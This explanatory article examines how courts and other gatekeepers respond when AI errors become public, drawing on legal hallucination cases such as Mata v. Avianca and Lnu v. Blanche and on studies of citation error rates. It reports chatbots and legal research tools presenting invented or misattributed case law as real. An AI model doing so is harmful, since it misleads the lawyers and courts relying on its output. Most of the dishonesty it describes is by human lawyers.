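# How Institutions Lose and Regain Trust in AI After Public Errors

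## What gatekeeping institutions do and what it means for them to trust AI

A gatekeeping institution decides who or what may act in a high-stakes field. Courts, medical boards, drug regulators, hospital accreditors and driver-licensing agencies all do this. As lawyers, doctors and companies have started using artificial intelligence (AI), these institutions have had to decide when people may rely on it, often in the weeks after an AI error became public.

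The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a federal trial court in New York. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel penalised two lawyers and their firm for filing court decisions that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had invented.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel, sets a two-year limit, which Mata had missed. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue the point, then to provide case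 law, then to show him more cases, and it generated summaries and excerpts of decisions that no court had issued. Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the response on March 1, 2023. LoDuca checked it for style but read none of the cases.

Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not find most of the decisions, and listed seven. Castel also searched, could not find several of them, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On April 25 LoDuca filed a set of excerpts, which also came from ChatGPT. The best known of the invented decisions is "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly a ruling of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. That court's clerk confirmed that it had never issued such a ruling. The docket number and the page reference each belonged to another case. Castel called the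 legal analysis "gibberish", and the plaintiff changes partway through from Susan Varghese, suing over a death, to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight.

By then the lawyers had made things worse for themselves. LoDuca had asked for more time, saying he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was. Schwartz had searched for the full text of "Varghese" and had not told the court that he couldn't find it. He then swore that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but conceded under questioning on June 8 that his only other research had been a failed attempt on the firm's usual service. Neither lawyer admitted that the cases were bogus until May 25, ten weeks after Avianca challenged them.

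On June 22 Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He also dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

A public AI error tends to be followed by exposure, an explanation from the people responsible, a penalty, and then new rules. In this instance, the new rules came from other judges. Castel did not need any, because he applied a duty of reasonable inquiry that long predates chatbots. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that by May 2024 more than 25 federal judges had issued standing orders on AI, which are rules that one judge sets for everyone who files in that judge's cases. The errors continued, and by mid-May 2026 Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 decisions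 worldwide.

### What gatekeepers control

Each gatekeeper controls something that people or companies need in order to work. A medical board grants and withdraws licences to practise. A transport agency issues the permits that companies need to run driverless cars. A court decides which evidence a jury will see and who may file papers on another person's behalf.

Gatekeepers use a few measures to protect that control. A sanction is a penalty, from a warning to loss of the right to practise. A disclosure rule requires people to say that they used AI. Product certification is approval of the tool itself by a regulator, accreditor or other outside body. Suspension temporarily withdraws permission.

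An institution can apply several sanctions and controls at once. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit fined two immigration lawyers whose briefs contained invented cases $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before the court for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether AI helped with a filing and, if so, which tool, and must confirm that the signer has reviewed the filing and its citations. The court also sent its order to the State Bar of California, which controls the lawyers' licences.

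Gatekeeping institutions have power over different people and companies. Rule 11, the federal rule Castel applied, covers lawyers, law firms and parties to a case, so he could not use it to penalize the software's maker. A regulator that certifies products deals first with the maker and may have little say over a person who uses the product badly.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. The definition researchers use most widely comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. People become exposed only when they act on this willingness, and in this model they do so when their trust exceeds the risk they see in the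 situation.

Relying on AI means acting on a system's output without checking all of it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates reliance from trust because other pressures also affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a doctor with forty charts to read may rely on a summary tool that she does not much trust.

A person or system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on, whether or not anyone relies on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* similarly treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Schwartz trusted ChatGPT and relied on it almost completely, but it was not a trustworthy source of case law.

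Lee and See call trust that exceeds a tool's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Both do damage. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. After an AI error, a gatekeeper therefore needs to match confidence to what the tool can do, which may mean less confidence than before, rather than only try to win confidence back.

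The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, past a certain threshold, the more you monitor people, the less you trust them. A court that tells lawyers to read every case they cite no longer trusts the AI tool on citations and instead trusts the lawyers to do the reading.

Scholars also disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties that the truster sees as acting with a will of their own. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Many philosophers agree, since a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray her. Lee and See do apply the concept to automation, because people respond to technology socially and their attitudes affect when they use it. Gatekeepers can work with either view if they separate the question of whether a tool performs well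 enough from questions about the motives and honesty of the people who build it, sell it and sign for its output.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. The three can vary independently, and a serious lack of any one can undermine trust.

Ability means the skills that matter in a particular domain. Schwartz, a state-court lawyer, lacked the ability to handle an unfamiliar question of federal bankruptcy law. ChatGPT also fell short, because it could imitate the form of a judicial opinion but could not reliably find a real one. Because ability is specific to a task, Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "do you trust them?" must be followed by "to do what?"

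Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster accepts, including matching words to actions. LoDuca's statement about his vacation clearly lacked integrity.

Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Mata shows no clear failure of benevolence, since Castel found that nobody had filed the fake cases for financial gain or out of personal animus. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a skilled, honest manager who has no particular attachment to an employee. The employee might hesitate to admit a mistake to this manager, who could use the admission to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A software company would fail its users in a similar way if it knew its product misread scans from some groups of patients and kept quiet to protect sales.

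The division matters in practice because one false citation can count against any of the three, and the remedies differ. Training may fix a lack of ability but will do little about lying. Castel's reasoning depended on this distinction. He held that a judge who opens sanctions proceedings without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing sanctions. The lawyers' evasions met that standard, though sloppy research alone would not have. He ordered no further training because the firm had already arranged some.

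Mayer and colleagues also warn that when an error is answered with tighter control, observers may attribute later good conduct to the control system and so learn less about the person. A lawyer who files clean briefs under a two-year verification order has shown that the order works on him, but it is harder to say how he will behave when it lapses.

### Four things an institution may trust

When a court accepts a brief, or a hospital accepts an AI reading of a scan, it may be trusting the person who signs, the AI tool, the tool's maker, and its own checks. An error can damage trust in one of these without much affecting trust in the others.

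Mata did the most harm to trust in the people who signed the filings. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who files a paper certifies that, as far as a reasonable inquiry can show, its legal claims have a basis in existing law. LoDuca made no inquiry and relied on a colleague of more than 25 years. The harm was limited, since Castel accepted that the lawyers' remorse was sincere and thought they were unlikely to do it again.

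Judges stopped trusting the tool as a source of cases, but they did not reject AI in general. Castel began his opinion by saying that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool". The Ninth Circuit judges took the same view three years later, holding that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, whatever produced the draft.

OpenAI, as the maker, paid no penalty. But makers can lose trust without a scandal in court. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant American legal research companies, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its AI product. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 legal questions to that product and to two from its rival Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. The three tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The companies have since had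 time to replace those products, but the gap between the advertising and the results is still evidence about the companies.

The court's checks worked in Mata. An opponent noticed the problem within two weeks, the judge looked into it himself, and a clerk at another court confirmed what he found. The checks worked less well in the Ninth Circuit case, where the government's lawyers did not flag the invented cases in their brief. One of the lawyers who were later sanctioned found two of them while preparing for oral argument, and the judges found the rest.

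Another check failed after Castel ruled. He attached the fake "Varghese" opinion to his order, with a watermarked warning not to cite it. A law librarian, writing in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), recalls that Westlaw and Lexis both initially included the opinion's full text and added live links to its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days both companies had replaced the text with an image. The librarian also points out that we know only about the cases in which someone got caught, so successful exposures cannot show how well the checks work.

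### Fabrications and inaccuracies

All these errors are hallucinations, meaning false content that a generative AI system presents as fact. Without source documents, a language model produces text that fits the patterns in its training data. That data may contain little about an obscure case, so the model can produce a plausible name or date that is wrong. Legal research products try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database and gives the model the documents it finds. This helps, but the search may return the wrong documents, and the model may misinterpret them even when they are the right ones.

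Magesh and colleagues therefore apply two tests to an answer. They ask whether it is correct, and whether the sources it cites support it. An answer that fails either test counts as a hallucination. The Ninth Circuit judges drew on this work to separate two kinds:

- A fabrication invents its source, such as a court case that does not exist. The judges also count an invented quotation from a real case.
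- An inaccuracy cites a real source for something the source does not say.

The filings in Mata included both invented decisions and misrepresented real ones. Castel noted that the real authorities in the March filing did not support the points at issue, except for one authority and part of another. Charlotin's entry for the case lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

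Fabrications are easier to catch than inaccuracies, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation and find nothing. Catching an inaccuracy requires opening the source, reading it and comparing it with the claim. On the question of whether small translation errors should count against an asylum seeker's credibility, one of the Ninth Circuit briefs cited *Singh v. Gonzales*, a real decision, but that decision concerned a late request to reopen a case. The judges thought that inaccuracies may do the profession more harm in the long run, because lawyers and judges are more likely to miss them.

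The distinction also shows how little a maker's promise may guarantee. Some companies have used "hallucination" to mean only an invented source, and LexisNexis's claim was about links to real documents. Magesh and colleagues observe that, by this standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would be free of hallucinations. When they asked the LexisNexis product for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by a different judge.

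People make the same kind of mistake. In warning lawyers about inaccuracies, the Ninth Circuit judges cited the 2024 tests by Magesh and colleagues but swapped the results, giving Westlaw's tool a hallucination rate of 17% and Lexis's 33%. The tests had found that Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the others. The source is real and contains both figures, so a check that only confirmed the citation would have missed the error.

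## Establishing what failed and how often

When an AI error becomes public, the gatekeeper usually knows only that a document or decision was wrong. It still has to find out what failed and how often, because the remedy depends on both. If a tool invents one in fifteen citations, disciplining one lawyer will not solve the problem. But banning the tool may do more harm than good if one lawyer ignored clear warnings and others use it with care.

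### Tool, user, supervision or deployment

A tool fails when its output is false, and a user fails when they rely on output that needed checking. Supervision fails when the person who signs or manages the work does not look at it. Deployment fails when an organisation gives people a tool without the connections, settings or instructions they need to use it safely for the job.

In Mata, the tool, the user and supervision all failed. ChatGPT invented the cases, Schwartz did not confirm them, and LoDuca signed without reading them. Deployment failures are easier to miss. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities had appeared across eight court filings. The lawyer who used the AI mistakenly believed that the platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations.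 Telling her to be more careful solves only part of the problem, because her colleagues may believe the same thing.

An investigator can usually tell these failures apart using the prompts and raw output, the tool's settings and data sources on that day, the guidance staff had received, and the names of everyone who reviewed the document. If the false citation appears in the raw output, the tool produced it; otherwise, somebody introduced it later. Repeating the query is a weaker test, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time and the vendor may have changed the model.

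Courts rarely identify the AI tool that produced an error. In October 2026, the legal data company Vaquill examined the 587 entries for American lawyers in Charlotin's database and found that only 117 named a tool. Most of the others listed it as "Implied" or "Unidentified". In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a lawyer named two legal research products, Casetext and vLex, among her sources, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit did not determine which had produced the errors. A court can penalise the lawyer who signed a filing without knowing which tool was at fault, which leaves little evidence about which products are unsafe.

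The 117 entries also don't show which tools are more reliable. About 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and between 30 and 40 name a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear most often only because more lawyers use it.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on legal hallucinations. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

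Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court or tribunal discusses AI use more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin leaves out cases in which one side merely accuses the other, but he includes some decisions where AI use was alleged and never confirmed, which he describes as a judgement call. An entry records the court, date, type of party, tool, kind of error and outcome.

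The total counts database entries, though people often misread it as the number of sanctions against lawyers. Many entries record only a warning, and 116 of the 587 American lawyer entries carry a professional sanction. One dispute can also produce several entries. A copy of the database from January 2026 has two entries with the same date for what appears to be the same Maryland lawsuit. Charlotin also lists people other than litigants and their lawyers, including a judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh and a prosecutor in California.

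On November 23, 2026, Robert reported 2,334 cases in total and gave the count for each quarter of the year. Subtracting the quarterly counts from the total gives the number of cases from earlier years.

| Date of decision | Entries |
|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2025 | 944 |
| January to March 2026 | 462 |
| April to June 2026 | 435 |
| July to September 2026 | 376 |
| October 1 to about November 23, 2026 | 117 |
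| Total | 2,334 |

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports an October count of 2,203 entries, of which 1,264 dated from 2026 and 939 from earlier years.

On October 12, Vaquill counted 2,184 entries in the database's downloadable file. Of these, 1,492 (68%) were American and the rest came from dozens of other countries. Among the American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves, 587 involved lawyers, and about 20 named neither, with one entry counted in both groups. The lawyer entries numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 through October 12, with one undated. The figures agree with UNC Law Library, which in June put the American split at about 60% self-represented and 40% lawyers.

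Charlotin attributes his strong coverage of American cases to the accessibility of court information there, so a country with few entries may have few errors or may publish fewer decisions. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate collection, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classes 64% as involving litigants without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or law-firm teams, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, so his total is not directly comparable with Charlotin's.

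The two big legal research services, Lexis and Westlaw, provide another check because both now attach a warning to decisions that discuss hallucinated citations. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library counted 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. The three counts were close for federal courts (about 720, 673 and 645) but far apart for state courts (about 340, 216 and 152), so the state figures are much less certain.

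Even where the three sources agree, they all omit errors that nobody caught. A lawyer who spots a fake citation and quietly withdraws the brief leaves no entry either. The database also omits AI-assisted filings without errors.

The counts have fallen since the first quarter of 2026. In April, Charlotin said the rate was still increasing, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). By November he largely credited better models and tools for the decline and did not regard hallucinations as a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert.

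The decline of 59 between the second and third quarters may shrink as older decisions enter the database. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and Robert's article, but only 117 of all its entries dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from before October.

### The missing denominator

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. Charlotin's database counts some of the errors but not the opportunities, so it can't be used on its own to calculate a rate.

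American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 by early October 2026, a 74% increase. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents lawyers filed in either period. If they filed 100,000 in 2025, the rate that year would be 207 entries per 100,000 filings. The table shows how that rate would have changed under different assumptions about growth in filings.

| AI-assisted filings in 2026, to early October | Growth since 2025 | Entries per 100,000 filings | Change in the rate |
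|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | Up by half | 241 | Up 16% |
| 174,000 | Up 74% | 207 | None |
| 300,000 | Tripled | 120 | Down 42% |

The choice of 100,000 does not affect the percentages, but whether AI use became more or less dangerous depends on how much AI-assisted filings grew. The comparison also covers only about nine months of 2026 but all of 2025. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 466 entries, 2.25 times the 2025 figure, so AI-assisted filings would have to grow by 125% for the rate to stay level.

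The count also depends on how often someone catches the errors. If judges and opponents caught one false filing in five during 2025, then became more suspicious and caught one in three during 2026, entries would rise from 207 to 345 even if lawyers filed the same number of false documents. This rise would account for most of the actual increase.

To calculate an error rate, researchers have tried to estimate how many court filings use AI by looking for AI-written text. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The detector wrongly flagged one of 800 samples from before chatbots became common, which suggests few false alarms.

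Detectors can also give very different results. Stanford researchers calibrated detectors for legal writing using filings from Charlotin's database, which almost certainly contain AI text. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Paraphrasing can also hide AI text, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which it cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%.

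Surveys measure the number of users instead. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites one in which 96% of law firms' summer associates reported using AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That share grew by a fifth, but it counts someone who drafts one email with AI the same as someone who drafts every brief with it. None of these sources establishes how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers filed in 2025 or 2026.

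The same problem affects comparisons between groups. People without lawyers account for 59% of the American entries in the database. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases made up only 16.8% of federal civil cases outside prison litigation in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-run average of 11%. Self-represented people therefore seem to appear in the database more often per case. They may check less or use AI more, or judges may examine their papers more closely. Lee cautions that his British percentages cannot establish which group makes more errors, and the same is true of the American figures.

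### Error rates in controlled tests

In a controlled test, researchers know the denominator of the error rate because they ask all the questions. In the best-known study of commercial legal research products, published in a journal in 2025, Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan before they saw the results.

With about 200 questions per product, chance could move the lower figure by about five percentage points in either direction and the higher one by six or seven. The questions also included false premises, so the results do not measure how often a lawyer's everyday queries go wrong.

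Citation errors have not declined steadily with newer models. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Each had been the default model for free users, so the test is relevant to people without lawyers. The researchers gave every model the same 92 prompts, asking for documents like those that had got people into trouble in court, then checked more than 8,000 citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions.

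The earlier GPT-3.5 models invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations. That rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 was statistically significant.

The error rate per citation understates the risk to a whole document. If a brief contains ten citations and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one false citation is about 12% at GPT-4o's rate and 49% at GPT-5.1's. Real errors probably cluster in difficult passages, which would lower the share of affected briefs. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so checking their work took more effort.

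GPT-5.1 is no longer current, so Charlotin could be right that tools improved during 2026. Liu and colleagues show only that improvement up to late 2025 was not steady, and that an institution cannot assume a tool's next version will make fewer errors.

Their definition was also narrow, counting a citation as false only if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. It left out real cases cited for the wrong point. Demir's October count of Charlotin's database found 933 matters, or 42%, in which someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support.

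Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, list eight ways a legal answer can fail, including citing a nonexistent source, applying law from the wrong jurisdiction, and relying on outdated law. In their main example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An answer of yes could cite a real rule about appeal deadlines, but another part of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A test that checked only whether the citation exists would pass this answer. An institution comparing two published error rates should therefore first compare what each study counted as an error.

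Demir tested whether models would indicate that no suitable authority was available. He used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each missing a description of what a cited case had decided, and had the models choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 passages he replaced the right description with a wrong one, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those passages.

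Four other models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30% to 61%. The most cautious of them also rejected 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, while every text-generating model rejected less than 8% of them. Demir ran the text generators on their lowest reasoning settings, and a multiple-choice test is very different from drafting a brief. His percentages measure a tendency to guess when the evidence is missing. An investigator can look for the same tendency by asking a tool questions that have no valid answer.

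### What a clean record proves

After an error, a vendor or lawyer may point to a long run of work without problems. The strength of that evidence depends on how many tasks the run included and how well anyone checked them.

Suppose that a tool fails with probability p each time, and that the trials are independent, so that one failure makes another no more or less likely. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

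- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

If a tool makes no errors in 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The tool might never fail, or it might fail once in every 100 uses. A tool that fails on average once in every 300 uses would have a 37% chance of getting through the test without an error. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A lawyer who has used a tool without trouble for 30 briefs has shown only that its failure rate is probably below about 10% per brief.

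A long record is still useful after one failure. If a reviewer finds one error in 300 trials instead of none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The investigator should find out how many trials there were before deciding how much one failure matters.

Imperfect checking weakens the upper bound on the failure rate. If reviewers catch only half of all failures, 300 trials with no detected failure support a bound of 2%, not 1%. If nobody checked, the record supports no bound, however long it is. The same is true when a lawyer says that no judge has ever complained about a brief, because those trials were unchecked.

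The trials must also resemble the intended use. Ten citations to the same point of law in one brief are not independent trials, because one misunderstanding can make them all wrong. Accuracy on easy questions is a poor guide to accuracy on hard ones. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, results from the old version may no longer apply, as the rise in errors between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 illustrates.

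A court could estimate how often its filings cite invented cases without knowing which filings used AI. Clerks could draw 300 filings at random and check every citation. If they found no invented cases, the court could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its filings contained one. Repeating the check each year would show whether the rate was rising, which a count of published decisions cannot do.

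If clerks also drew a sample from before 2022, they could compare the error rate with that of people doing the same task. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson mention an invented citation in a 2009 filing but describe such cases as rare. Ordinary slips were probably more common. When they tried an automated checker on appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, they found more than ten citation mistakes, including a brief that gave the volume number of a real case as 216 instead of 276.

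### How organisations respond to AI incidents

Outside the courts, several public databases collect news reports of AI failures. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used three of them to study how organisations and other parties responded. They began with 9,705 entries, each represented by one media article, used a language model to extract the reported responses, and classified 6,893 of the entries.

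They started with a list of ways to reduce AI risk, drawn up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and found that it missed much of what the articles described. They added four categories: corrective and restrictive actions; legal, regulatory and enforcement actions; financial and market controls; and avoidance and denial. Across the three databases, these categories account for about 9,600 of 24,000 labels, or 40%. In each database, 77% to 81% of classified entries have at least one of these labels. Both figures include lawsuits, restrictions and payments as well as denial, so the figures for denial alone would be lower.

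Popchanovska and colleagues treat denial as a different kind of response from a weak attempt at repair. They draw on a theory of crisis communication that separates denying responsibility, playing it down, and rebuilding trust through apology or compensation. They combine it with a safety engineering approach that treats accidents as failures of control. On this view, an organisation that denies a fault can delay the information regulators and courts need to act, so the harm may last longer.

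The data cannot show which responses worked. An article may report a promise that the company never kept, or advice that users never followed. The researchers did not check whether anyone carried out the reported actions, whether harm fell afterwards, or whether the same failure returned. To judge a response, a researcher would need to follow similar organisations that responded differently and know how much each kept using its system. A company that withdrew its tool and then reported no further incidents might have fixed the fault, or might have stopped using the tool.

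## What the responsible person says and does after an error

Court orders are better evidence than news reports of how a response to an AI error affects trust, because judges often record what a lawyer said about the error, when, and how that statement affected the penalty. News reports rarely show whether a company's response restored anyone's trust.

### Lnu v. Blanche

In June 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit fined and suspended two lawyers in the immigration appeal *Lnu v. Blanche*, Mike Singh Sethi, who signed the briefs, and William Rounds, who argued the case. Sethi's opening brief cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them.

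Both sides asked the judges to decide the appeal on the written briefs alone. The judges refused, and Rounds came across the two invented cases while preparing for the hearing. If the judges had agreed, the errors might have gone unnoticed.

Sethi then filed a motion to correct the brief, calling the two citations "typographical errors". He asked to replace "Eduardo" with *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay" with *Lai v. Holder*. The names sound alike, but the volume and page numbers are different, and so is the year of *Lai*. Neither replacement supported the point he was making. Sethi had cited "Lay" on how much weight to give affidavits from absent witnesses. *Lai* does not mention affidavits, so his motion also changed "affidavits" in the brief to "corroboration". He overlooked a second passage that cited "Lay" about affidavits, and he did not mention the false quotations.

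At the hearing in October 2025, Rounds told the judges that it looked like "a copy and paste error or something like that". They asked whether AI could have produced the errors, and he denied three times that anyone had used it. About a minute and a half after the first denial, he conceded it was "possible" that the person who drafted the briefs had used AI. He then said that this person was not yet licensed to practise law, and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases the drafter cited.

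The judges granted the clients' petition two weeks later, but they also ordered both lawyers to explain why they should not face discipline. By then the judges had found five more invented citations, including "Eduardo" again, in two other briefs that Sethi had filed.

In their reply, the lawyers conceded that AI use was "probable" and apologised. They said they had hired a licensed lawyer to read all future briefs by unlicensed staff. But they maintained that they had honestly believed the false citations were typing mistakes, partly because their firm banned AI. They also defended the replacement cases, and Rounds misdescribed a real case, *Udo*, as one about relatives who had given the wrong name for a hotel, when Udo himself had given it.

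Sethi also tried to correct one of the other briefs. He listed its two invented citations as "errors" and supplied real ones, without saying that the original cases had never existed. The judges held that this was not enough, because replacing an invented case with a real one does not withdraw the earlier claim that the invented case was real.

The judges concluded that both men had known since the motion to correct that these were not typing mistakes. They also inferred that the lawyers had chosen *Udo* and *Lai*, the nearest real cases, because they wanted to hide where the false ones came from. The judges had no direct evidence of what either lawyer believed, and the lawyers had not asked for a hearing where they could have testified. The judges' criticism of the denials at the hearing is harder to dispute. They said that "Candor requires admissions of uncertainty", and Rounds could not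 have known that AI "was not used", because he had not drafted the briefs and nobody had vetted the drafter's citations.

In the order, the judges also wrote that any other lawyer who learns of an error in a filing should immediately tell the court and the opposing lawyers. The lawyer should describe the kind of error, such as an invented case or a gross misrepresentation of a real one, and explain how it happened, including any use of AI. The judges saw "no upside" in hiding AI use, since the other rules apply whatever caused the error.

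They added that if Sethi and Rounds had admitted the AI use in the motion to correct, and apologised for failing to check the brief, "lesser sanctions may have been warranted". They said the penalty, including the six-month suspension, was severe because the pair had repeatedly failed to be candid.

Sethi and Rounds also had ten days to give a copy of the order to their clients, the opposing lawyers and the presiding judge in every case they had pending in any state or federal court, and to every lawyer at their firm. They then had 24 hours to certify that they had done it.

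Every lawyer at the firm must attach a sworn statement on AI use to filings. For the next two years, that statement must also certify that all citations and quotations "refer to existing authority". This wording covers fabrications but not inaccuracies. The ordinary signature rule covers both, because the court treats a signature as a promise that the filing's contents are accurate.

### Prompt admission and a false excuse

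Lawyers for a family suing Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes in Wyoming handled a similar error more openly. On January 22, 2025, they filed motions in limine (requests to keep certain evidence from the jury) that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), on February 6 Judge Kelly Rankin ordered the three lawyers who had signed the motions to explain themselves. They withdrew the motions the next day, and three days after that they admitted that an AI platform had invented the cases.

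Rudwin Ayala, who drafted the motions, said he had uploaded his draft to an AI tool run by his firm, Morgan & Morgan. He gave the court the instructions he had typed, including "add more case law regarding motions in limine". In a sworn statement, *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* (Morgan, 2025), his supervisor called the risk that a court might rely on invented cases "a nauseatingly frightening thought". The lawyers paid the other side's costs of answering the motions, and the firm added a notice to its software telling users to verify AI output themselves.

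Rankin praised their honesty and recommended that other lawyers in the same position take the same steps before any penalty is imposed: withdraw the filing, be open about the AI use, pay the other side's fees, and show that they have put safeguards in place. He still fined Ayala $3,000 and the two other lawyers $1,000 each, and he revoked Ayala's permission to appear in the case. He also noted that they could have acted sooner, because Walmart's side had raised the possibility of AI a week before his order.

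Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer, had a chance to admit his error before anyone asked. In May 2023 he used ChatGPT to add cases to a motion to set aside a judgment against his client, and he filed the motion the evening before the hearing without reading the cases. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Stipulation to Discipline Pursuant to C.R.C.P. 242.19* (2023), an agreement between Crabill and the state's disciplinary lawyers, reproduces the text messages he sent the next morning. At 10:02 he told his paralegal that all his citations from ChatGPT were "garbage". Ten minutes later, when she asked whether he would withdraw the motion, he replied that he had no idea what to do and was looking for real cases.

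Crabill did not mention the mistakes until Judge Eric Bentley raised them at the hearing, and then he falsely blamed a legal intern. Six days later he filed an affidavit explaining that he had used ChatGPT. He later said that he had panicked and had wanted to escape embarrassment more than blame.

Colorado follows the American Bar Association's standards for lawyer discipline, which match the penalty to the lawyer's state of mind. The two sides agreed that Crabill had been negligent in relying on ChatGPT. Negligence of that kind alone usually calls for an admonition, a mild reprimand, if it does little or no harm. They also agreed that he had acted knowingly when he failed to withdraw the motion and misled the judge, and that this called for suspension. The Colorado Presiding Disciplinary Judge's *People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023) suspended him for a year and a day. He had to serve 90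 days and could avoid the rest by completing two years of probation. Both sides counted his inexperience, his clean record and recent deaths in his family in his favor, as well as the late affidavit, which they treated as a good-faith effort to put things right.

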